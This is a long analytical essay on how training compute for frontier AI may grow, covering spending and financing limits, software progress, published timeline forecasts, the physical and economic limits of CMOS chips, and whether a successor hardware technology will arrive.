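The growth in cost is less certain than the growth in compute. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that costs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1, and projected that the largest runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027. These costs are amortised, so each run is charged only for the share of the hardware's life it uses. For models such as GPT-4, chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars, while energy was 2 to 6% of the total. If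 budgets grew 2.4× a year and price-performance 1.49×, compute would grow 3.6× a year, so a forecaster should not combine this cost estimate with the 5× trend.

### How the role of spending became clear in 2018

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", reported that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, or about tenfold a year. From 1959 to 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. OpenAI attributed the faster growth partly to specialised chips, but mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

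In its original post, OpenAI calculated that doubling every 18 months, as under Moore's law, would have produced only a 12-fold increase over the same period. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes this passage. On a logarithmic scale, a 12-fold increase is about a fifth of the actual growth.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long anyone could afford this. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. The price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so he calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (He made a small slip in converting the growth rate, and the range should be about 1.05 to 1.3.)

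Carey set the ceiling at 1% of US GDP, or $200 billion, because the country had spent about that share on the Manhattan Project at its peak. The trend would reach $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in roughly four years, and the $200 billion ceiling in five or six. Hardware a thousand times cheaper than expected would extend the trend by only three or four years, because costs were rising so fast.

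The trend ended long before it reached either ceiling. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional committee that he expected it to last another five years on proven hardware. If training compute had grown tenfold a year from AlphaGo Zero's 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, a run in late 2025 would have used about 10³¹ FLOP. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

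However, starting from AlphaGo Zero exaggerates the slowdown. Epoch AI leaves the program out of its own trend because most of the training compute went into simulating games to generate data. Including it makes growth look faster before 2017 and slower afterwards.

Carey thought the growth might soon carry AI past some interesting milestones. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, pointed out that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, summarises his argument that if recent AI progress took such a huge increase in computation, more computation probably achieves less than people had assumed. Progress would also slow when companies could no longer afford the increases. Anyone extrapolating from recent AI progress still has to answer this objection, since about three quarters of the growth in training compute comes from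 spending.

### An illustrative model

This section calculates how long developers would take to reach 10³⁰ or 10³³ FLOP, assuming the largest training run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. These targets are round numbers chosen to make the effect of price easy to see, not estimates of what transformative AI requires, although both lie within the range of the biological anchors.

A run of 10³⁰ FLOP is 2,000 times as large as the 2025 run. If compute grows 5× a year, developers will reach that size in 4.7 years, or late 2029. If prices freeze and spending keeps growing 3.5× a year, they will need 6.1 years. Ending the price decline therefore delays the run by less than a year and a half.

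But this delay is short only because budgets keep growing to cover it. Suppose the 2025 run cost $200 million, roughly what the 2.4× trend implies. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP would then cost between $60 billion and $75 billion if prices keep falling, but $400 billion if they stop falling. The higher cost might well stop the spending growth that the calculation depends on.

If training compute grows 5× a year for four more years and spending then stops growing, a training run in 2029 will use about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 625 times as much as the 2025 run. The larger target requires another factor of 3,200, and without better software, all of it has to come from cheaper computation.

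| Price of computation after 2029 | Years after 2029, price alone | Date | Years after 2029, with software progress of 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls tenfold every 4 years | 14 | 2043 | 4.8 |
| Falls at 1.49× a year | 20 | 2049 | 5.4 |
| Falls tenfold every 13 years | 46 | 2075 | 6.3 |
| Stays flat | Never | Never | 7.3 |

The fastest rate is the one AI Impacts found for the 25 years to 2015, and tenfold every 13 years is the middle of the range it found in 2017. Both are measured rates, so a forecaster could have defended either, and the dates they give are 32 years apart. The date also depends on when spending levels off. Each extra year of 5× growth before then brings the date forward by about three years if price-performance improves 1.49× a year, and by about eight years at the slowest rate in the table.

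Software progress removes most of these differences. At 3× a year, it covers the remaining factor of 3,200 in about seven years even at flat prices, and a price decline of 1.49× a year shortens the wait by only two years. This assumes that the target refers to 2029 software. If it refers to 2025 software, the improvements before 2029 count too, and the wait at flat prices falls to a little over three years.

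Epoch AI's 90% interval for the rate of software progress runs from 2× to 6× a year, so the wait at flat prices could be anywhere from four and a half to nearly 12 years. Even 2× a year is faster than any of the measured price declines.

### How long budgets can keep growing

AI companies' spending on computation has not levelled off so far. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* page reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. These sums also pay for experiments and for serving customers, so they do not directly measure the cost of training runs.

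The leading companies have been able to grow this fast partly because they use only a fraction of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. If two companies with a combined 20% share quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

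After that, they can't grow faster than the industry. Continuing to grow 4× a year would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI expects that spending to total perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling it every year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about 8% of today's world economy. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

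Financial analysts expect spending to level off much sooner. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the capital spending of the biggest cloud companies rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. I put little weight on the plateau, because analysts' recent forecasts have been far too low. Between January and July, their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion to about $730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026).

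The cloud companies can't keep paying for growth like this out of income. Capital spending at the five largest is growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%, according to Epoch AI findings reported by The Decoder. If those trends continue, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, had already fallen to $1.2 billion in the year to March, from about $26 billion a year earlier.

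AI companies can still borrow to fund computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind capacity for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the plan. Investors lent $34.5 billion to a company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of that loan. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing pays 8.5%.

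Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The evidence is good but narrow, because it comes from lenders who were willing to finance one fast-growing company, mostly with a guarantee from a supplier that benefits from the deal. If AI revenue disappointed, lenders and suppliers could lose money at the same time, and the next deal would be harder to arrange.

Construction takes time as well. In an earlier essay, Epoch AI estimated how lead times grow with the size of the investment:

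| Investment in computing | What the company has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | Wait for a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

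On this estimate, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait before investors can see whether the last increase paid off. A straight extrapolation would put a $1 trillion cluster in about 2030, but these longer lead times delay it to about 2035. The extrapolation started from OpenAI's computing stock growing 2.2× a year. OpenAI has since sped up. Brockman testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Lead times have not slowed OpenAI yet, but most of the spending so far has been at a scale where lead times are fairly short.

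A single training run can grow faster than the industry for some years because it uses a small share of the industry's computing power. At a third of its peak speed, an H100 would take about 47,000 years to do the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of the 2025 run. About 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of that year, so the run used around 0.3% of what they could do in a year at that speed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5× a year. If training runs grow 5× a year and the world's computing power grows 2.5×, the largest run's share doubles each year and would still be only about 5% after four years.

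Four more years of growth at 5× a year, as in the model, therefore looks physically possible. It is less certain that a company would spend that much on one AI model. Spending also could not keep growing 3.5× a year through the following decade. From $200 million in 2025, it would exceed the size of today's world economy in about 11 years.

### Whether software progress would last without more computation

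The most important number in the model's last column is the threefold software progress, which researchers have observed only while their supply of computation was growing rapidly. They find better methods largely by running experiments. Epoch AI warns in its essay on lead times that slower growth in computing would mean fewer or smaller experiments and make new algorithms harder to discover.

Experiments already use a lot of computation. A March 2026 report on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page found that final training runs account for a minority of AI companies' spending on computation for research and development. A company that could no longer add chips might shift some between experiments and the final run, but this would slow one source of progress to help the other.

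Nobody has measured what would happen if the growth stopped. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forecast by Vladimir Nesov, guessed with low confidence that if companies froze both their computing power and their hiring, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve after two or three years. The commenter expected a delay because companies would learn to use their existing staff and chips more effectively.

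In the illustrative model, that guess lengthens the wait for the remaining factor of 3,200 from seven years to 12 if prices stay flat. Software would improve 3× a year for two and a half years after 2029, then at half that rate on a logarithmic scale, or about 1.7× a year. If the rate kept halving every two and a half years, which the commenter did not predict, the total improvement would never exceed 3⁵, or 243-fold, and developers would never reach the target.

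Falling hardware prices therefore affect the forecast in two ways, by allowing bigger training runs and more experiments. If price-performance grows 1.49× a year, a company with a fixed budget can run ten times as many experiments after about six years, which might be enough to keep software improving. If prices are flat, the company gets neither. A forecaster who relies on software to make up for stalled hardware has to assume that researchers can keep finding improvements with the same amount of computation.

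Flat spending could also slow the price decline. The same commenter expected unusually fast gains in price-performance until 2030, partly because chip makers were spending more on research. If their sales levelled off, they would have less money for that research. A forecaster who assumes that budgets stop growing should therefore probably not assume that chips keep improving as fast as they did during the boom.

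### How much the published forecasts depend on price

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) calculated that the raw computing power of frontier training systems was growing 3.55× a year. Better price-performance contributed about 1.4×, and increased funding contributed the rest. He thought a $140 billion training system was borderline plausible in 2028, but that a $770 billion system in 2030 was probably impossible unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

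If funding stops growing after 2028, training systems will grow only by the 1.4× a year that comes from falling prices. They would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, then take another 22 years to do so again. The length of this second period is sensitive to how fast prices fall. It would be 19 years at Epoch AI's latest rate of 1.49×, and under 18 at Nesov's own 1.4× if budgets also grew by 10% a year. Commenters suggested that competition might eliminate Nvidia's profit margin, but Nesov replied that this would save at most 2.8 years.

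He also thought developers would run short of text. Many current models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. They need less computation to reach the same quality, but more data. He estimated that a very sparse model trained on a $140 billion system would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens, while the largest datasets companies had disclosed held about 40 trillion. Repeating the same text helps only up to a point, and cheaper chips don't solve the shortage.

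Events since then have weakened his conditions but haven't disproved the forecast. He doubted that training models to reason, by rewarding correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, would produce many new abilities. But Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. If growth like that continued, funding might not level off when he expected.

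The philosopher Toby Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027, but his view depends less on chip prices. He distinguishes the growth in training compute, which cheaper hardware helps, from the practical value of each tenfold increase, which it can't improve. His forecast can't be tested yet, and a slowdown in 2027 could have several causes because training runs are due to reach their optimal length at about the same time.

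Epoch AI says on its dashboard that the trends in compute, cost and power appear set to continue through 2030, but in its essays on lead times and on the leading companies' share of chips, it expects growth to slow within a few years. The more optimistic view depends little on price in the short run. If prices froze, companies would have to increase spending 5× a year instead of about 3.4× to keep training compute growing 5× a year. After four years, their budget would be about five times larger than if prices had kept falling. The 5× trend has held so far, although Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025.

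Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made the most pessimistic of these forecasts in 2023, estimating a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, including inventing the algorithms, developing cheap, capable robots, and avoiding a war over Taiwan. Their definition was demanding because it required AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

The least likely step, at 16%, was running an AI equal to one human worker for less than $25 an hour. They expected hardware to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude in 15 years, or 36% a year. At the recent rate of 49% a year, it would improve by 2.6 orders of magnitude. They assumed that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, while Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ was enough. That difference is larger than any plausible error in the price trend.

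Still, hardware prices don't explain most of their pessimism. If computation were free, making that step certain, their estimate would rise only from 0.4% to 2.5%. If the production of enough chips and power, which they put at 46%, were also certain, the estimate would be about 5%. They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low result. Even an 80% chance at every step gives just 11%. Their defence was that each probability already assumed success in the earlier steps. That is the right method but hard to apply, because a world that had already invented cheap, fast-learning AGI might solve the remaining problems far more easily than people expect today.

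The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives chip prices a much smaller role. Its model combines growth in computation with research labour, which comes from humans and, increasingly, from AI systems that automate their work. A slower price decline would reduce the computation available for training and experiments, but AI labour could offset some of the loss. The model's dates therefore depend heavily on how much research AI systems can do with a limited number of experiments. This is also the main uncertainty in the illustrative model once spending stops growing.

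## Estimating what conventional silicon has left

The calculations so far assume that price-performance improves at a steady rate for as long as the forecast requires, 46 years in one case. CMOS chips can't improve forever, because transistors can't be smaller than atoms and switching them always takes some energy. A forecaster can estimate how much improvement is possible within these limits and end the trend there.

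### Limits on transistors and wires

Silicon's crystal structure repeats about every 0.5 nm, so no working part of a silicon transistor can be much smaller than that. The practical limits are larger. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, collected published estimates, which include about 3 nm for gate length and 1.3 nm for the insulating layer beneath the gate. Below such sizes, electrons tunnel through barriers that should stop them, and the transistor leaks when it is off. When it is on, the current begins to decline dramatically if the silicon channel is very thin, according to *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* from imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the leading chip makers.

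Supply voltage also has a lower limit. At room temperature, even an ideal transistor needs 60 millivolts at its gate for each tenfold change in current, whatever its size. A chip could in theory run on 36 millivolts, but its transistors would then conduct only about four times as much current when on as when off, which would cause errors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, think that correcting these errors would probably cancel the energy savings. They put the practical minimum between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 volts today.

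Leakage is a smaller problem than it once seemed. Ho and colleagues calculate that if each of the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked 10 nanoamperes, a typical figure for older designs, the chip would waste 520 watts. In the 2010s, manufacturers switched to FinFETs, in which the gate wraps around three sides of a raised fin of silicon. If each transistor leaked only as much as one FinFET that has been measured, the chip would waste about a hundredth of a watt.

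Wires are harder to improve. A circuit has to charge a wire to send a signal along it, and the energy this takes is:

**wire energy per operation = capacitance per unit of length × average length × number of wires charged × voltage²**

The capacitance of a centimetre of wire stayed at about 2 picofarads from 2007 to 2022, even as chips shrank, so most of the energy savings have to come from shorter wires and lower voltages. Long wires use especially large amounts of energy. According to Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, while reading a single bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore uses about as much energy as 500 operations.

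### From the Landauer limit to a limit for CMOS

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases a bit. The amount is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Ordinary logic erases bits all the time. For example, an AND gate that outputs a zero keeps no record of which of three possible inputs produced it. (Reversible computing tries to avoid the limit by keeping that information.)

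An H100 draws 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so each operation takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is about 240 million times the Landauer limit, but CMOS can't improve by nearly that much. The table shows how the gap narrows, using the middle of the ranges that Ho and colleagues chose.

| What the minimum includes | Possible improvement over an H100 |
|---|---|
| One erased bit per operation | 240 million-fold |
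| About 4,800 transistor switches per operation | 50,000-fold |
| About 60 times the Landauer limit for each switch | 850-fold |
| The energy to charge wires | 207-fold |

Ho and colleagues based the number of switches on a simple 4-bit multiplier, which has about 300 transistors. Only about a tenth of them switch in each operation, but a real chip also needs control circuits, so they allowed for 30 to 3,000 switches. They assumed that a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as many switches as a 4-bit one, because the number of steps in multiplying by hand grows with the square of the number of digits.

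Each switch must also use far more than the Landauer limit, or random heat would flip bits by accident. Ho and colleagues allowed for roughly 10 to 350 times the limit. (They give the limit itself as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but the slip hardly matters with a range that wide.)

The estimate comes from drawing random values from the range for each input and calculating the efficiency thousands of times. The median result is a 207-fold improvement, and one standard deviation is a factor of about five in either direction, which gives a range of roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold. If efficiency keeps doubling about every 2.7 years, as it has since 2000, improvement will end in the mid-2040s at the median, and between about 2037 and 2050 across that range.

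The estimate is probably optimistic about conventional chips. It includes short wires inside the arithmetic unit but largely leaves out moving data to and from memory. It also allows for very low voltages, at which circuits run slowly, so a buyer would need more chips to do the same work in the same time, and the most efficient chip might not be the cheapest to use. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues excluded optical links and computing inside memory, either of which manufacturers could add to otherwise ordinary CMOS chips.

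Newer chips have used little of this room for improvement. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second and 1,000 watts, which makes it 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 and leaves room for about a 130-fold improvement. The B200 can also do about 9 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second, and measured against the 4-bit limit, its efficiency could still improve 520-fold. The estimates differ because going from 16 bits to 4 should in theory improve efficiency by a factor of 16, but the B200 gains only a factor of four. Designers may be able to recover part of that difference, or the theory may ignore energy use that doesn't fall with the number of bits.

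### A forecast of when GPUs stop getting faster

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu looked at speed instead of energy. They fitted the 32-bit speeds of 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 to two variables, the number of cores (small processing units) and the size in the name of the manufacturing process:

**log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nm)**

By this formula, doubling the cores makes a GPU 1.9 times as fast. Halving the process size without adding cores makes it only 1.3 times as fast, so shrinking helps mainly by making room for more cores.

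They then extended both trends to their limits. The process size stops shrinking somewhere between 0.7 and 3 nm, most likely around 2030. Designers can keep adding cores for a few more years by building each one from fewer transistors, but no GPU in the data had fewer than 600,000 transistors per core, and in the model these gains end around 2033, after which speed stays flat. The model predicts that top GPUs will reach this plateau between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

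Chips have already reached the bottom of that range. The RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card that Nvidia released in 2025, has a peak 32-bit speed of about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. But this measure is a poor guide to progress in AI chips. From Nvidia's H100 to its B200, both AI chips, ordinary 32-bit speed rose by only about a fifth, while 16-bit speed in the matrix units more than doubled. The model leaves out matrix units, which perform most of the computation in AI training, so its plateau could arrive without slowing the improvement of AI chips.

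The size limit is also less reliable than it looks. The 0.7 nm figure comes from a prototype whose fin was a single layer of molybdenum disulfide, not silicon. The model applies this figure to the names of manufacturing processes, which Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) describes as marketing. In a "2 nm" process, neighbouring gates are about 48 nm apart. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found that names and real dimensions had shrunk at similar rates in the past, but manufacturers can call a process "0.7 nm" long before its transistors shrink to that size.

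Hobbhahn and Besiroglu would have preferred to forecast FLOP/s per dollar but found prices too hard to estimate, according to a forum discussion of *Predicting GPU performance*. They roughly estimate that a dollar would buy 10²² to 10²³ FLOP at the plateau if owners used each GPU for three years. This seems to be a mistake, because it is the total that one GPU would perform in three years. If the GPU cost $10,000, a dollar would buy 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

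### What chip makers plan to build

The industry's plans rely less and less on shrinking transistors. Manufacturers are now replacing FinFETs with gate-all-around transistors, in which current flows through a stack of thin sheets and the gate surrounds each sheet. This reduces leakage and lets more current through. According to imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap*, the design should last at least three generations.

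After that, chip makers plan to stack the two opposite types of CMOS transistor instead of placing them side by side. Always Be Curious reports that Intel's experiments with this design shrank logic circuits by 30 to 50%. Stacked transistors could enter production around 2033, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*.

Manufacturers are also moving the power supply to the back of the chip. At present, power comes in from the front and may pass through 15 or more layers of wiring before it reaches the transistors. Supplying it from the back wastes less power and leaves more space at the front for signal wiring.

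imec's roadmap gives the dimensions it expects for a standard cell, the basic block from which designers build logic. A cell's area is proportional to its height times the spacing between gates, so the gain in density follows directly. The letter A stands for angstroms, or tenths of a nanometre.

| Process | Expected | Gate spacing × cell height (nm) | Gain in density |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | In production | 48 × 132 | |
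| A14 | 2028 | 45 × 115 | 1.22× |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 × 98 | 1.26× |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 × 80 | 1.23× |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 × 64 | 1.25× |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 × 50 | 1.38× |

Gates get no closer together between 2030 and 2036. Over the whole 12 years, density rises 3.2-fold, doubling about every seven years. Doubling every two years would have raised it 64-fold. Even the slower pace depends on stacked transistors that nobody mass-produces yet.

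TSMC claims similar gains for its own processes. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) lists these:

| Process | Compared with | Volume production | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Chip density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | N2P | 2027 | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | 1.07–1.10× |
| A14 | N2 | 2028 | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | 1.2× |

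A customer gets either the extra speed or the lower power, not both in full. A16, which supplies power through the back of the chip and is meant for AI chips, has slipped from 2026. TSMC says the process will be ready this year but that volume production depends on customers. In 2029 it plans to follow A14 with A13, which TSMC (2026) says will take up 6% less area.

Cutting power by 25 to 30% means 33 to 43% more operations per joule. If a new generation brings that gain about every three years, efficiency doubles every six or seven years, and a 207-fold improvement would take about half a century. AI chips have improved more than twice as fast because designers also found better architectures and used numbers with fewer bits. A forecaster who expects the faster rate to continue is mostly relying on further design improvements, since the manufacturing roadmap alone would not produce it.

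Chip stacking and larger packages also add computing power. By 2028 TSMC plans to offer a package that holds about ten large computing dies (pieces of silicon) and 20 stacks of memory. The buyer still pays for every die, so a larger package lowers the price of an operation only by keeping the arithmetic units busier. imec also wants to divide chips into layers and make only the densest logic on the most expensive process, which should save money. But stacked layers are harder to cool, because the heat from all of them has to escape through the same area.

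### The rising cost of wafers and factories

Each generation also costs more to make. Press reports put TSMC's price for a 2 nm wafer at about $30,000 but disagree about how much more that is than the price of a 3 nm wafer. TrendForce cites supply-chain sources who put a 3 nm wafer at $25,000 to $27,000, so the increase would be 10 to 20%. Sims's *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%* relays a report of a 66% increase, which implies that a 3 nm wafer costs only about $18,000. A 2 nm wafer costs roughly twice as much as a 5 nm wafer, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*.

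Cost per transistor has already stalled. TSMC's next step, A14, fits only 1.2 times as many transistors onto a wafer as N2, so cost per transistor will rise again if TSMC charges more than $36,000 for an A14 wafer.

A leading-edge factory costs $20 billion to $30 billion, according to SemiWiki, and its lithography machines are getting more expensive. These machines use light to print each layer's pattern from a mask, a kind of stencil. The newest type, High-NA, can print details as small as 8 nm in one exposure, compared with 13 nm for the current type. Tom's Hardware's *Intel CFO confirms that 14A will be more expensive to use* puts the price at $380 million per machine, up from $235 million.

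It is unclear whether the new High-NA machines will lower the cost of a chip. One High-NA exposure costs 2.5 times as much as a current one, according to an analysis cited in Tom's Hardware's *Intel has championed High-NA EUV chipmaking tools*. Based on exposure costs alone, the machine saves money if one exposure replaces three current ones, but not if it replaces two. TechInsights argues that the costs are about equal even when it replaces two, because a factory would otherwise need two of the older machines.

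High-NA also makes large AI chips harder to print. More Than Moore's *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* explains that the largest chip High-NA can print in one exposure is 429 square millimetres, half the current maximum. Each of the B200's two logic dies measures about 800 square millimetres. Manufacturers can print a large die in two halves and join them, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML* reports that this slows the machine from 175 wafers an hour to about 125.

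Larger masks would solve this, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, thinks the new masks would raise productivity by 40% (Engadget, *Samsung and TSMC hope AMSL's new machines will help*). Intel already uses High-NA for some layers of its processors (ASML, 2026). But TSMC plans to introduce High-NA only from 2030 and to have the larger masks fully ready by 2033 (Huang, 2026, *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target*). Makers of the largest AI chips will probably not get the full benefit before 2033.

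### How prices could fall after shrinking stops

Most of the price of an AI chip has little to do with transistors. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that Nvidia's gross margin on the B200 is about 80%, which implies a price of about $32,000. Of the roughly $6,400 production cost, memory accounts for $2,900, packaging for $1,100, and the logic dies for less than 15%.

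That last figure can be checked using Epoch AI's assumptions that a wafer costs $17,000 and about 60% of the dies work. Roughly 64 dies of 800 square millimetres fit on a wafer, so about 38 work and each costs around $450. The B200 uses two, for about $900. Making these logic dies free would cut the chip's production cost by only about a seventh.

Lower margins could therefore reduce the cost of computing more than any other change. Selling at cost would cut the price fivefold, but Nvidia could not survive on that for long because the $6,400 excludes research, software and other overheads.

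If chips stopped improving, owners could also use each one until it broke. They now replace working chips because new ones are so much better. Using a chip for eight years instead of four halves the hardware cost of each operation but doesn't change the electricity cost.

Production experience lowers costs by reducing waste. Epoch AI assumes that 65 to 95% of packages work, and a failed package wastes the dies and memory inside it. If the share of working packages rose from 80% to 95%, and the share of good dies from 60% to 90%, the production cost would fall by about $1,000, or a sixth. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Once yearly output stops growing, each doubling takes twice as long as the previous one, so this source of savings also fades.

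Paying off the factories that make logic dies would make AI chips only slightly cheaper to produce. Suppose a $25 billion factory makes 50,000 wafers a month and its owner spreads the cost over five years. The factory then adds about $8,300 to the cost of each wafer, or 28% of a $30,000 price. Removing that from the logic dies would make a B200 about 4% cheaper to produce. The savings would be larger if memory factories were paid off too, but owners can keep the savings instead of lowering prices. TrendForce reports that TSMC is raising its prices in 2026 for wafers as old as 7 nm, which it has made since 2018.

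| Change | Example | Gain in computation per dollar of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Lower margins | From 80% to zero | 5× |
| Longer use | From four years to eight | 2× |
| Production experience | Fewer faulty dies and packages | 1.2× |
| Paid-off factories | Wafers 28% cheaper | 1.04× |

Together these one-time gains come to about 12-fold, or roughly six years of improvement at the recent rate of 49% a year. Higher memory prices could cancel some of that. Epoch AI assumed about $15 per gigabyte, and doubling that price would add $2,900 to the cost of each chip.

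### The floor set by electricity

Cheaper chips eventually stop helping because the owner still has to pay for power. Take an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000, running at 700 watts for four years, with electricity at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour:

**0.7 kW × 35,000 hours × $0.08 ≈ $2,000**

The hardware could become 13 times cheaper before its price fell to the cost of its electricity. Ho and colleagues did a similar calculation for a $30,000 chip running for five years at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, and got an electricity cost of $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price. The one-time gains in the last table would therefore be enough to bring hardware costs down to about the cost of electricity.

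Cooling and buildings bring that point closer. If cooling and other losses add 30% to the power, the bill rises to about $2,550. If a data centre costs $10 for each watt it can supply and lasts 15 years, the chip's 910 watts of capacity cost $9,100, or about $2,400 for four years' use. On these assumptions, power and buildings together cost about $5,000, and the hardware would have to become only five times cheaper to cost the same.

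Both of these costs depend on how many watts the chip draws, so more efficient chips reduce them. This gives a rough ceiling for the whole price trend. The chip, its power and its share of the building now cost about $31,000. If chips were free, the total would fall to $5,000, a sixfold improvement. If efficiency also rose 207-fold, the total improvement would be about 1,300-fold, or between 250-fold and 6,500-fold within one standard deviation of Ho and colleagues' estimate. Free chips are impossible, so the true ceiling is lower unless electricity or buildings get cheaper.

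A 1,300-fold improvement is a little over ten doublings, or about 18 years at the recent rate. The laboratory in the first example, which needed a thousandfold improvement, would use up nearly all of it. In the illustrative model, reaching 10³³ FLOP on a fixed budget required a further 3,200-fold improvement after 2029. On the central estimate, conventional silicon could not provide that without better software, whether prices fell quickly or slowly. In Cotra's model, the price of computation can fall about a million-fold from its 2020 level, at least a hundred times further than these figures allow.

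## Judging whether post-CMOS hardware can take over

If a forecast requires more than the roughly 1,300-fold improvement that silicon might still provide, it depends on a successor to CMOS arriving by a certain date. Some forecasters assumed that a successor would appear because one always had in the past.

### The argument that a successor always comes

Kurzweil described Moore's Law as the fifth technology to make computing exponentially cheaper. Earlier machines used electromechanical parts, then relays (electromagnetic switches), vacuum tubes and individual transistors. He accepted that any one technology follows an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. But whenever one levelled off, he argued, another took over. Computing speed per dollar went from doubling every three years before 1950 to doubling every year by 2001. He thought it obvious that the sixth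 technology would be circuits built in three dimensions.

Five technologies make four handovers, all of them successful. A rule from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of another success after s successes in n trials:

**chance of success = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)**

For four successful handovers out of four, the rule gives five sixths, or 83%. That is probably too high, because Kurzweil chose his cases in retrospect. He counted relays and vacuum tubes as two technologies but treated the switch from nMOS to CMOS as part of one, and dividing the history differently would change the answer. The early cases are also doubtful, because a doubling every three years is growth of 26% a year, while Nordhaus found only about 3% a year before the 1940s. If only the later handovers count, from vacuum tubes to transistors and from transistors to integrated circuits, the rule gives 75%.

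Neither percentage helps with timing. Nordhaus found that progress slowed sharply in the 1970s, when integrated circuits were already in use. Clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s, and no new kind of switch has made them rise again.

Kurzweil proposed a mechanism for continued exponential growth. In his model, computing power is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so both grow exponentially forever. But the equations have no term for a physical limit or for the years it takes to develop a replacement technology, so they assume the continuity he wanted to explain.

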